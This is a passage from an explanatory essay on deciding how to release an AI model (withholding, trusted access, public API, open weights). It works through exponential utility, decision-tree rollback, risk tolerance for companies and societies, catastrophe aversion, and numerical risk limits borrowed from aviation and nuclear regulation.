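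An API release that is better than withholding the model may still be worse than another kind of release. To compare the API with trusted access, a developer replaces B in the formula with B minus the certainty equivalent of trusted access. The API is better than trusted access only if its chance of catastrophe is below 0.81% under expected value, 0.26% at R = 500 or 0.071% at R = 250.

The formula also helps a developer decide which estimate to improve. The benefits are small compared with R, so doubling the API's benefit roughly doubles its break-even probability. Doubling the loss has a much larger effect. Under expected value it halves the break-even probability, but at R = 200 it cuts it about 150-fold, from 0.035% to 0.00023%. A risk-averse developer should therefore spend more effort on the size of the worst outcome than on the exact size of the benefit. (Losses much larger than R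 create problems of their own for exponential utility.)

### Rolling back a tree

Analysts evaluate a tree with several choices and chance events by working from the end points back to the start, a method called *rollback* or folding back.

1. Write the value of each outcome at the end of its path.
2. Take a chance node whose branches all have values, and replace it with one number. This is the expected value for a risk-neutral decision-maker and the certainty equivalent for a risk-averse one.
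3. At a choice whose branches all have values, keep the best branch and cross out the others.
4. Repeat until the first choice has a value.

Working backwards is necessary because the value of an early choice depends on what the decision-maker would do later. To value a pilot release, for example, the decision-maker must know which results would lead to a full release.

In SAS's *Attitudes Toward Risk*, an example from the same software, an oil prospector must decide whether to drill when the cost of the well and the amount of oil are both uncertain. With a risk tolerance of $700,000, rollback gives drilling a certainty equivalent of −$13,580. Not drilling has a value of zero, so the prospector should not drill.

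The tree can also split the API release's catastrophe risk into two chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail during the year and, independently, a 1% chance that a capable attacker is trying to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe happens only if both are true, so its probability is still 0.1%.

When the tree puts the safeguards first and R = 500, the analyst starts with the branch where they fail. That branch has a 1% chance of ending at −990 and a 99% chance of ending at 10, so its certainty equivalent is −20.97. If the safeguards hold, the result is 10. That leaves a 10% chance of −20.97 and a 90% chance of 10, for a certainty equivalent of 6.82.

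Another analyst might draw the attacker first. Once a capable attacker is active, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the certainty equivalent of that branch is −237. A 1% chance of −237 and a 99% chance of 10 again has a certainty equivalent of 6.82. The intermediate value is very different, but the final value is the same, as it should be, because the order in which someone draws two independent events shouldn't affect whether to release a model.

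### Why exponential utility makes rollback simple

In the first version of that tree, the analyst replaced a branch with −20.97 without considering what had happened earlier. Exponential utility allows this because it has the *delta property*, which means that if every outcome of a gamble rises by the same amount, the gamble's certainty equivalent rises by that amount too.

Adding c to every outcome x multiplies each e^(−x/R) by the same factor, e^(−c/R). The average is multiplied by that factor too, so converting it back into dollars adds c to the certainty equivalent. Money gained or lost earlier in the tree is such a constant. It shifts the value of every later branch by the same amount, so it cannot change which one is best.

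The same property holds for the API's benefit. An analyst can include the benefit of 10 in the end points, writing 10 and −990, or can write 0 and −1,000, calculate a certainty equivalent of −3.18, and then add the 10. Both methods give 6.82. Predictable costs work the same way. If the API also caused a steady $3 billion a year of ordinary cybercrime, its certainty equivalent would fall by exactly 3 at every value of R.

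With other utility functions, the value of a gamble usually depends on how much money the decision-maker already has. Suppose the earlier firm, whose utility is the square root of its money in millions of dollars, faces a gamble with equal chances of winning $44 million and losing $36 million. If it has $100 million, it will end with $144 million or $64 million. The square roots are 12 and 8, which average 10, the square root of the $100 million it already has, so the gamble is worth nothing to it. The gamble would be worth about $3 million to the firm if it had $400 million, and −$16 million if it had $36 million.

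Now suppose the firm has $100 million and, before it can gamble, a lawsuit will either bring in $300 million or cost $64 million. The firm should accept the gamble if it wins the lawsuit and refuse it if it loses. An analyst who valued the gamble only once, using the firm's present $100 million, would assign it a value of zero on both branches and miss this difference. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $250 million, the gamble is worth $0.8 million after either result, so one calculation is enough.

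The firm can still use rollback if the analyst adds up the gains and losses on each path, writes the firm's total money at the end point, and averages utilities instead of certainty equivalents. The analyst then converts utility back into dollars after the total is known. Decision-tree software from the University of Texas enforces the use of end-point totals by accepting returns only at end points once a user selects any of its utility functions.

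The extra work grows with the length of the tree. Ten yearly reviews with two possible results each produce 1,024 possible histories. Many may leave the developer in the same position, with the same model and evidence. An analyst using exponential utility can solve each such position once, but with most other utility functions the analyst must solve it separately for each amount of money the decision-maker might have by then.

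In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, in general, the best choice at each step of a many-step decision process depends on the current situation and the total accumulated so far. With exponential utility, the total no longer matters. They also find a shortcut for power functions, a family that includes the square root. In a repeated casino game, a gambler with such a utility function always bets the same fraction of the money in hand. But this works because the stakes are proportional to the gambler's wealth, and the damage from a misused model does not scale that way.

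Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) show in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, among risk measures that change smoothly with the distribution of outcomes, only expected value and exponential utility always give the best plan when an analyst works backwards without tracking the total so far. They add that exponential utility loses this property if the calculation gives later years less weight, as Commey's model of release does. The analyst can restore it by converting every amount to its present value before starting.

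Exponential utility keeps the calculation simple by assuming that past losses never affect later decisions. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), which studies how traders limit their losses, describes the practical advantage for a trading desk, which can decide from its current position and the market without the history of its trades. The assumption is less attractive for AI releases. Under it, a government that had just suffered a trillion-dollar disaster would judge the next model with the same R as before, although it might well have become more cautious. An analyst who thinks this matters should carry the total through the tree and use another utility function.

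### Rules that do not use expected utility

Rollback also limits which rules a decision-maker can use. In *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Sarin and Wakker (1994) require that an analyst can replace each chance node with a certainty equivalent, and can swap or merge two successive chance events without changing the result. They prove that anyone who accepts both requirements must also accept independence, the central assumption of expected utility. Independence means that when two options give the same result in some event, the size of that result does not affect which option is better.

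The average loss in the worst 10% of cases, a measure that some risk managers use, does not meet the second requirement. In the API example, there is a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and that loss falls entirely within the worst 10% of cases, so the average there is 10. Applying the measure one node at a time gives a result ten times as large for the same risk. If the safeguards have failed, there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so the worst-10% average at that node is 100. There is a 10% chance of reaching that node, so the worst-10% average at the start is also 100.

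Someone might accept this if they care when people learn about a danger as well as how large it is. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) considers rules whose risk values must be consistent over time. It shows that if those values depend only on the probabilities of the final losses, the rule must belong to the exponential family (which here includes expected value), even with only two periods. If the values can also depend on when information arrives, many other rules are consistent, including ones that apply a worst-cases average at every node. A regulator who adopts one of these other rules needs to fix the order and number of steps in advance, because otherwise a developer could change its model's apparent risk by redrawing the tree.

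### The mean-variance shortcut

Analysts often replace the exact formula with an approximation:

CE ≈ expected value − variance / (2R)

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, and here it equals p(1 − p)L². The approximation is exact for exponential utility when the outcomes follow a bell curve, and it works well for small losses. For a release with a 2% chance of losing 50, the exact deduction for the risk at R = 500 is 1.051 and the approximate one is 1.049.

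For a rare catastrophe it can be badly wrong.

| Risk tolerance | Public API, exact | Public API, approximate | Trusted access, exact | Trusted access, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 500 | 6.82 | 8.00 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| R = 250 | −3.05 | 7.00 | 0.66 | 1.70 |
| R = 200 | −17.5 | 6.50 | −0.93 | 1.65 |
| R = 100 | −304 | 4.00 | −114 | 1.40 |

The approximation favours the public API in every row, and would do so for any R above about 63. A developer with R = 100 that relied on it would release the model and believe it had gained the equivalent of $4 billion. Under the developer's utility function, the release would actually be as bad as a certain loss of $304 billion.

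The cause becomes clear when the exact deduction is written as a series. For small p it is roughly

pL × (1 + L/(2R) + L²/(6R²) + L³/(24R³) + …)

The shortcut keeps the first two terms in the bracket and drops the rest. When L is a tenth of R, the dropped terms add less than 0.2%. When L is five times R, as it is at R = 200, the first two terms add up to 3.5, while the whole series adds up to 29.5. The probability p does not appear inside the bracket, so making the catastrophe rarer does not make the shortcut more accurate. The shortcut is reliable only if the largest possible loss is small compared with R.

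The exact exponential formula also needs caution here. *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications* (Kirkwood, 2004) used simulated decisions to test when an exponential function is good enough. It was good enough for many analyses, often without any need to question the decision-maker about attitudes to risk. But Kirkwood warns that the decision-maker's own utility function may need closer study if the possible loss is at least as large as the possible gain, and the API's possible loss is about 100 times its benefit. An analyst can use the certainty equivalents above to see how risk aversion changes the choice, but should not treat the second decimal place as meaningful.

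### Origins and use

The method comes from work in the 1960s and early 1970s. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964) gave a measure of how risk-averse a utility function is at each level of wealth. For an exponential function the measure is always 1/R, so a single number describes it. Pratt also discussed decreasing risk aversion, in which people become less averse to a given gamble as they grow richer. The exponential function does not capture this. Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis* includes an early discussion of why someone who solves decision trees in this way should maximise expected utility.

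Ronald Howard and James Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) extended the calculation to processes that move between states over many periods, and showed how to find the plan with the highest certainty equivalent. *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) explains that they began by assuming the delta property, which restricts the utility function to a straight line or an exponential. This assumption let them work backwards one period at a time.

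No developer or government appears to have published a release decision that it reached by rolling back certainty equivalents. Every table above would fit in a small spreadsheet, but a developer would have to publish its estimate of the chance of catastrophe and how much risk aversion it applied.

Academic models of release come closer, but they use averages. In Commey's model, harm can rise faster than the attackers' lead over defenders, which gives extra weight to a large lead. The model applies no further risk aversion to the total, and the user has to supply the social cost of a catastrophe.

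In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the release decision as a game in which an attacker tries to exploit software flaws and a defender tries to patch them. Each chooses their best move in every round, whereas a decision tree like the one above treats an attack as a chance event with a fixed probability. The researchers solve the last round first and work back to the developer's choice of when to release. They find that giving defenders the model before everyone else is better for both the defenders and the developer than either immediate public release or withholding. A tree with fixed probabilities could miss part of that advantage because it would leave out how attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to the release.

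## Choosing how risk-averse to be, and on whose behalf

In the worked example, the public API was the best choice at a risk tolerance (R) of $500 billion, and withholding the model was best at $200 billion. The right choice of R depends on who bears the losses. A company acting for its shareholders and a government acting for a whole population can agree on every probability and still decide differently.

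### Finding a company's risk tolerance

An analyst can estimate R by asking an executive about a bet with an even chance of winning some amount or losing half of it. Most executives would accept the bet when the stakes are small and refuse it when they are very large. R is roughly the winning amount at which the executive is indifferent. For example, an executive who is indifferent to a bet that would win $400 million or lose $200 million has an R of about $400 million. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) credits this reading of R to Ronald Howard. For exponential utility, the exact R is about 4% higher than the winning amount, which hardly matters given how unsure people are of their answers.

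Howard also found, in interviews with top executives, that R was typically about one-sixth of the book value of a company's equity (what its accounts show as belonging to shareholders). Two of his associates suggested one-fifth of its stock-market value instead. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) shows that both rules are based on three oil and chemical companies that Howard assessed in the 1970s. The rules roughly agreed then because the companies' market values were slightly below their book values. By 2005 they no longer agreed. For ExxonMobil, the market-value rule gave an R of $70.4 billion and the book-value rule gave $18.5 billion. A third rule, one-quarter of the annual exploration budget, gave $241 million.

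An executive's answer may also reflect their own finances. Bickel looked for costs to shareholders that would justify such low values of R. The costs of bankruptcy and of raising outside money explained little. A better but still partial explanation was that managers have much of their own wealth tied up in one company and need compensation for the risk.

Shareholders who own small pieces of many companies have less to fear from any one of them. Smith shows that each would want the company to use an R equal to their personal risk tolerance divided by their share of the company. An investor with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns one ten-millionth of a company would therefore want it to use an R of $1 trillion. But Smith considers only risks unrelated to the investors' other income. A catastrophe that cost $1 trillion would probably damage their other investments too, so they would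 want the company to be more cautious than that R implies.

### What a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $4 billion from a public API, as part of the $10 billion benefit to society in the worked example. If a catastrophe follows, the company loses the full $100 billion but no more. Its own decision tree therefore ends at −$100 billion, while society's ends at −$990 billion. Victims, insurers and governments bear the rest of the loss.

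The company's R is $20 billion by the market-value rule. With its own loss capped, the company gets a certainty equivalent of about $0.7 billion from the API, so it releases the model. If it had to bear the full trillion-dollar loss, the certainty equivalent would be about −$858 billion.

The cap and the small R pull in opposite directions. The table shows each decision-maker's break-even probability for the API.

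| Decision-maker | Gain, $ billion | Result of catastrophe, $ billion | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, expected value | 10 | −990 | 1% |
| Company worth $100 billion, expected value | 4 | −100 | 3.8% |
| Same company, R = 20 | 4 | −100 | 0.12% |
| Company worth $2 billion, expected value | 4 | −2 | 67% |

A company whose managers are very risk-averse may be more careful than society would want. If its managers instead follow the interests of diversified shareholders, the company may accept nearly four times as much danger as society should. The worst case is a company with little left to lose. Bickel notes that limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, gives troubled firms a reason to take risks at their lenders' expense. The same incentive applies to risks that fall on the public, who, unlike lenders, can't protect themselves with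 a loan contract.

These figures apply only if courts would trace the catastrophe to the model and hold the developer responsible. If the company expected to escape liability half the time, its expected loss would fall by half and it would tolerate still more risk. A regulator should therefore not use a company's R or its estimate of the loss as society's.

### Risk tolerance for a whole society

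Economists often describe attitudes to risk by *relative risk aversion*, written γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people grow richer. If γ is 2, doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. In general, the value of an extra dollar at income c is proportional to c^(−γ), and risk tolerance is c/γ.

World income is roughly $114 trillion a year, or about $14,250 per person. The economist Charles Jones uses γ = 2 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). With that value, world society's R is about $57 trillion, or 57,000 in the units of the worked example. Smith's rule for shareholders gives the same answer. A person with an average income has a risk tolerance of $7,125, and dividing that by a one-eight-billionth share of the loss gives $57 trillion.

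At R = 57,000, the API's certainty equivalent is 8.99, almost the same as its expected value of 9. Trusted access comes to 1.90 and open weights to 3.91, so the ranking is the same as under expected value. Using world wealth instead of income would make R larger and bring the certainty equivalents closer to the expected values.

For trusted access to beat the API, R would have to fall below about 287, which requires a γ of almost 400. At that level, a 1% rise in income would cut the value of an extra dollar by 98%, and no one's preferences are like that. Even if the catastrophe killed 2.5 million people, the average for epidemics in Righetti's estimate, the loss would be $25 trillion and risk aversion would add only about a quarter to its weight.

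Arrow and Lind's *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) showed that when a government spreads the result of a project over enough people, the total cost of bearing the risk becomes negligible, so the government can go by expected value instead of adjusting for risk as private investors do. A trillion-dollar loss, for example, is about $125 per person if divided equally among everyone alive.

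Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, argue that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Each person's share of the project's result has to shrink as the population grows, and that result has to be independent of people's other income. A catastrophe could easily violate both conditions. A larger population does not reduce each person's exposure to an epidemic, and a catastrophe would reduce incomes at the same time as it killed people.

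Most of the loss in the example also consists of deaths, which can't be spread across 8 billion people the way a financial loss can. The figure of $10 million per life partly allows for this, because it comes from what people will pay to reduce a small chance of their own death. It therefore includes each person's fear of dying, but adds nothing for 100,000 people dying together.

### Jones on existential risk

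Ordinary risk aversion matters far more when the possible gains are also enormous. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. His answers concern existential risk and do not indicate how much risk of misuse is acceptable for a single model.

In Jones's first model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times annual consumption per person. That multiple rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

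With γ = 1, the multiple rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years. By then, consumption is 55 times as high and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, they should stop when it is 2%. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, even with γ = 1.

In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the yearly death rate from other causes, from 1% to 0.5%.

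| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption adds a limited amount of utility, so it cannot justify a large chance of losing everything. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk, because survival does not lose value the way extra consumption does. The release example is different because its $10 billion benefit is less than 0.01% of world income, and the utility curve is almost straight over such a small range.

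The results also depend on whose utility the analyst uses. In the first model with γ = 2, someone with half the average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption and would want to continue, while someone with twice the average values it at 13 times theirs and would want to stop immediately. Using a single R or γ for the world does not capture this disagreement.

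### Whether many deaths at once are worse

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this seriously could lower the acceptable risk.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines *catastrophe aversion* as preferring the risk with the less spread-out death toll when two risks have the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person would choose 100 certain deaths over a 0.1% chance of 100,000.

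Using a small R for society assumes a strong form of this preference. At R = 250, the risk of catastrophe lowers the API's value by $13.05 billion, which is equivalent to 1,305 certain deaths at $10 million per life. A regulator who used that R would let about 1,300 people die each year to remove a danger that kills 100 a year on average. At R = 200, the regulator would let 2,750 die. The ordinary reasons for risk aversion don't support that exchange, though someone may be willing to defend it.

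One argument for risk aversion is that a large enough disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. Sunstein thinks the second is worse, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is convincing for 200 million deaths but much less so for 100,000. Jones puts US deaths from Covid-19 at 1.3 million, and the country's institutions survived.

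The economic damage was still large, at nearly 4% of a year's output. An analyst can add such damage to the loss without changing R. If the damage doubled the cost of the catastrophe to $2 trillion, the API's expected value would fall from 9 to 8. Trusted access would become the better choice only if the total loss reached almost $9 trillion.

A disaster can also matter because of what people learn from it. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, criticise treating the social cost of an accident as proportional to N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1. With α = 1.2, one accident with 100,000 deaths would count as much as a million separate deaths. They argue that no function of N is adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. An attack that killed 50 people but showed that a widely available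 model could defeat existing defences might therefore be more alarming than a familiar kind of accident that killed 500. This is a good reason to worry about misuse, but R is a poor way to express that worry because it responds only to the size of the loss.

One argument against catastrophe aversion starts from what each person would choose for themselves. If everyone is equally likely to be a victim, 100 certain deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths both give each of 8 billion people a one-in-80-million chance of dying. Someone who cared only about their own survival would pay nothing to exchange one for the other. A government that taxed everyone to make the exchange would leave all such people worse off by their own judgement. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the standard ways of adding up welfare are neutral about catastrophes, and that non-neutral rules can override preferences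 that everyone shares.

People do care about more than their own survival, but this doesn't always make them want to avoid several people dying together. The US president and vice president travel separately so that one accident cannot kill both. But a family might sensibly prefer to take the same plane, because travelling separately makes it more likely that some of them will be left to grieve for the others.

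Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. One of two people, known in advance, could face certain death, or each could face an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) proves that any utility function over deaths that favours equal sharing of risk in this way must also favour the more variable death toll.

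*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* notes that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and extends the result to some correlated risks. A misuse catastrophe would affect many people through a common cause, so a regulator can often reduce the risk of one without distributing risk less equally. The conflict between avoiding catastrophe and sharing risk equally returns if withholding a model delays treatment for a small group of patients, who would then face a high risk of death so that everyone else could avoid a tiny one.

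Surveys give little support to the idea that the public is catastrophe-averse. Of 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

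However, people's answers vary with the question. When Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether one unidentified person out of 100 should die for certain or each should face an independent 1% chance of death, 100 of 118 people chose the certain death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks. One of the few studies to find catastrophe aversion was about nuclear accidents, which, like AI misuse, are unfamiliar and beyond the individual's control.

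Most of these surveys involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and people may be unable to feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 100,000. A regulator should not conclude from the surveys that large disasters deserve less weight per death, but also can't cite public opinion to justify an R of 250.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Some people think expected utility is a poor basis for caution. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) show that, as usually applied, it limits how much utility a person should give up to prevent a catastrophe, and that this limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. If life now is worth 100 units and the worst outcome is worth 0, removing a 0.1% chance of that outcome can never be worth more than 0.1 units. Exponential utility avoids this limit only because it sets no lower bound on the utility of a loss.

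The philosopher Lara Buchak offers an alternative in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In Buchak's theory, a person can care about how an option's outcomes are spread as well as how good each one is. The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and the value of the option is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here u is utility, and pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The function r, which rises from 0 to 1, determines how much weight that chance gets. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight, so the worst outcome has more influence.

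With r(p) = p² and utility measured in dollars, the API is worth −990 + 0.999² × 1,000 = 8.00. Trusted access is worth 1.80 and open weights −5.9. Squaring roughly doubles the weight on a rare catastrophe. That is enough to reject open weights, but the API is still well ahead.

If r(p) is a whole-number power of p, trusted access first overtakes the API at r(p) = p⁹. Someone with that function would sell an even chance of winning $100 for 20 cents. A function that bends sharply only near certainty would avoid this absurdity, but its exact shape would be hard to justify. In later work, Buchak argues that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This gives governments a reason to use a cautious r, but they still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

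The standard objection is that people who follow this theory may make a plan and then refuse to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose again that the API's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, after which there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. This time the developer would notice the failure and could withdraw the API at a cost of $15 billion. The developer uses r(p) = p².

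Before release, a plan to keep the API open if the safeguards fail is worth 8.00, and a plan to withdraw it is worth −5 + 0.9² × 15 = 7.15, so the developer plans to keep it open. But once the safeguards have failed, staying open is worth −990 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −9.9 and withdrawing is worth −5, so the developer now wants to withdraw. A developer using expected value would keep the API open at both points, because doing so loses $10 billion on average and withdrawing costs $15 billion.

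A defender of Buchak's theory can reply that the developer should either stick to its original plan or foresee its change of mind and value the API at 7.15 from the start. Under the first reply, the developer would have to keep running a model that it now thinks it should withdraw. Under the second, it would pay up to $850 million before release to give up its power to withdraw the model, which is strange for a theory that is supposed to support caution.

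## Setting a fixed limit on catastrophic risk

Under expected value, exponential utility and Buchak's theory, a large enough benefit can make up for almost any chance of catastrophe. A risk limit prevents this. The developer first rules out every form of release whose risk exceeds the limit, then chooses the best of the remaining options, usually by expected value. Benefits count only in the second step, so a release that exceeds the limit is ruled out even if it would bring in $10 trillion. At least one option always remains, because withholding the model adds no risk.

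Many people find this closer to how safety ought to work. An aviation regulator doesn't let a profitable airline fly with weaker wings.

### What to put the ceiling on

A *probability limit* is the maximum added chance of a catastrophe allowed over a stated period. In the worked example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows only withholding and trusted access, and the developer chooses trusted access because it has the higher expected value, $1.9 billion. A limit of 1 in 1,000 also allows the public API, which becomes the best choice with an expected value of $9 billion. A limit of 1 in 100 allows open weights too, but the API is still the best choice.

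Tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore costs $7.1 billion a year in expected value. The developer gives up $8 billion of benefits to prevent 90 expected deaths. That is about $89 million per death, nearly nine times the $10 million the example assigns to preventing one. A regulator can set the stricter limit without calculating the cost per death prevented, but it should probably know that cost.

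An *expected-harm limit* caps the total found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. One example is the threshold T in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Another is the $1 billion limit. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, trusted access could meet that limit only by cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public-API level. In the worked example, every catastrophe costs $1 trillion, so an expected-harm limit of $1 billion a year has the same effect as a probability limit of 1 in 1,000.

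The two limits can lead to different decisions when losses differ in size. A release that adds a 0.01% chance of losing $50 trillion meets a probability limit of 1 in 10,000, but its expected harm is $5 billion. A release that adds a 0.5% chance of losing $100 billion has an expected harm of only $0.5 billion, but it breaks both probability limits if a loss of that size counts as a catastrophe.

Financial firms often limit the losses in their worst cases instead. Their simplest measure is *value at risk*, the smallest amount that losses have at least a given probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. The 99% value at risk is zero for the public API, which has a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe, and for open weights, which have a chance of exactly 99%. A ceiling on this measure would allow every option in the example.

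*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1% for the 99% CVaR. For the API, a tenth of those cases are catastrophes and the rest have no loss, so the average is $100 billion. The table gives all the measures in billions of dollars, before counting benefits.

| Form of release | Added chance | Expected harm | 99% value at risk | 99% CVaR |
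|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted access | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Public API | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Open weights | 1% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

The API provides a benefit of 10 in every case, so counting it would lower the CVaR to 90. A regulator should leave it out. Otherwise, a release with a benefit of 100 would appear to have no risk, and benefits would again justify accepting the danger.

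In this table CVaR is always 100 times the expected harm, so a ceiling on CVaR rules out the same releases as a ceiling on expected harm set 100 times lower. Above a 1% chance of catastrophe, CVaR is the worse measure because it stops rising while expected harm continues to rise. CVaR is 1,000 whether the chance is 1% or 30%, because the worst 1% of cases are all catastrophes either way.

The 99% CVaR also doesn't single out the very worst outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe from the API had a 90% chance of costing $500 billion and a 10% chance of costing $5.5 trillion. The added chance of catastrophe, the expected harm and the 99% CVaR would all stay the same. The change would appear only in something like the worst 0.01% of cases, where the average loss would rise from $1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. A regulator worried about the most extreme losses needs a fraction that small, and then has to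 rely on guesses about events that have never happened.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have had numerical risk limits for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed several to see what AI developers and regulators could borrow. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

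Between those two figures, a British operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A regulator applying the same test to the API would compare the $8 billion of benefits given up by moving to trusted access with the $0.9 billion of expected loss avoided, a ratio of about nine to one. People could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate, and critics have long complained that the principle is vague.

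The nuclear limit applies to the risk to one person, and even open weights look safe by that standard. They add about a one-in-eight-million chance per year that any given person dies, well under one in a million. But a limit on individual risk can still allow a small chance of many deaths at once, so many regulators set a separate limit for such accidents. They often draw this limit as a line on a graph of *frequency-fatality curves* (F/N curves), which show how often accidents kill at least N people, for each N. An installation passes if its curve stays below the regulator's line everywhere.

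The slope of the line shows how much extra weight the regulator gives to large accidents. If an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, the regulator gives large accidents no extra weight. The Dutch nuclear regulator's line is steeper. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 100,000 deaths, it would allow a chance of 1 in 10 trillion. The public API's risk would be ten billion times that limit.

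The Dutch limit is too strict for the model, because it applies to nuclear plants and the people they endanger, while a model can have users and victims anywhere. But there is no obvious fairer limit. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for some fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

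Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators are an exception. They followed aviation's example in working out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it misses most of the value of a scientific advance or a free model.

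The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. If the world's aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would happen about once every 20 years. An AI regulator has to decide whether its limit applies to each release, each year or each company. A one-year limit fits the business calendar but could miss a weapons project that takes several years.

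### From risk limits to capability thresholds

Most AI companies instead use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Developers can test for this ability far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should still set risk limits, because a model's abilities are only a stand-in for the harm it could cause. A company that sets separate ability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may accept much more danger in one field than in the other without noticing. If it measures both risks in deaths and dollars, it can compare them. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could do this with risk estimates alone, without setting a limit. A regulator that limits the harm itself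 can also let developers find better or cheaper safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing so fast.

Koessler and colleagues worry mainly that the risk estimates aren't good enough. There is little record of past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that a regulator must decide which harms to count. Someone must also decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin. Koessler and colleagues respond that companies already make these decisions, without saying so, every time they release a model.

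They recommend that a company define risk limits, use them to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, the limits should inform both decisions without determining either. For instance, exceeding a limit might require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

To turn a limit into a threshold, a developer needs to model how an ability leads to harm. In the earlier example, ten attackers a year each have a 0.05% chance of success. A limit of 1 in 1,000 allows the AI to raise each attacker's chance to 0.06%, an increase of a fifth, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows only 0.051%, an increase of a fiftieth. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a trial of that size couldn't show that an AI model meets either limit.

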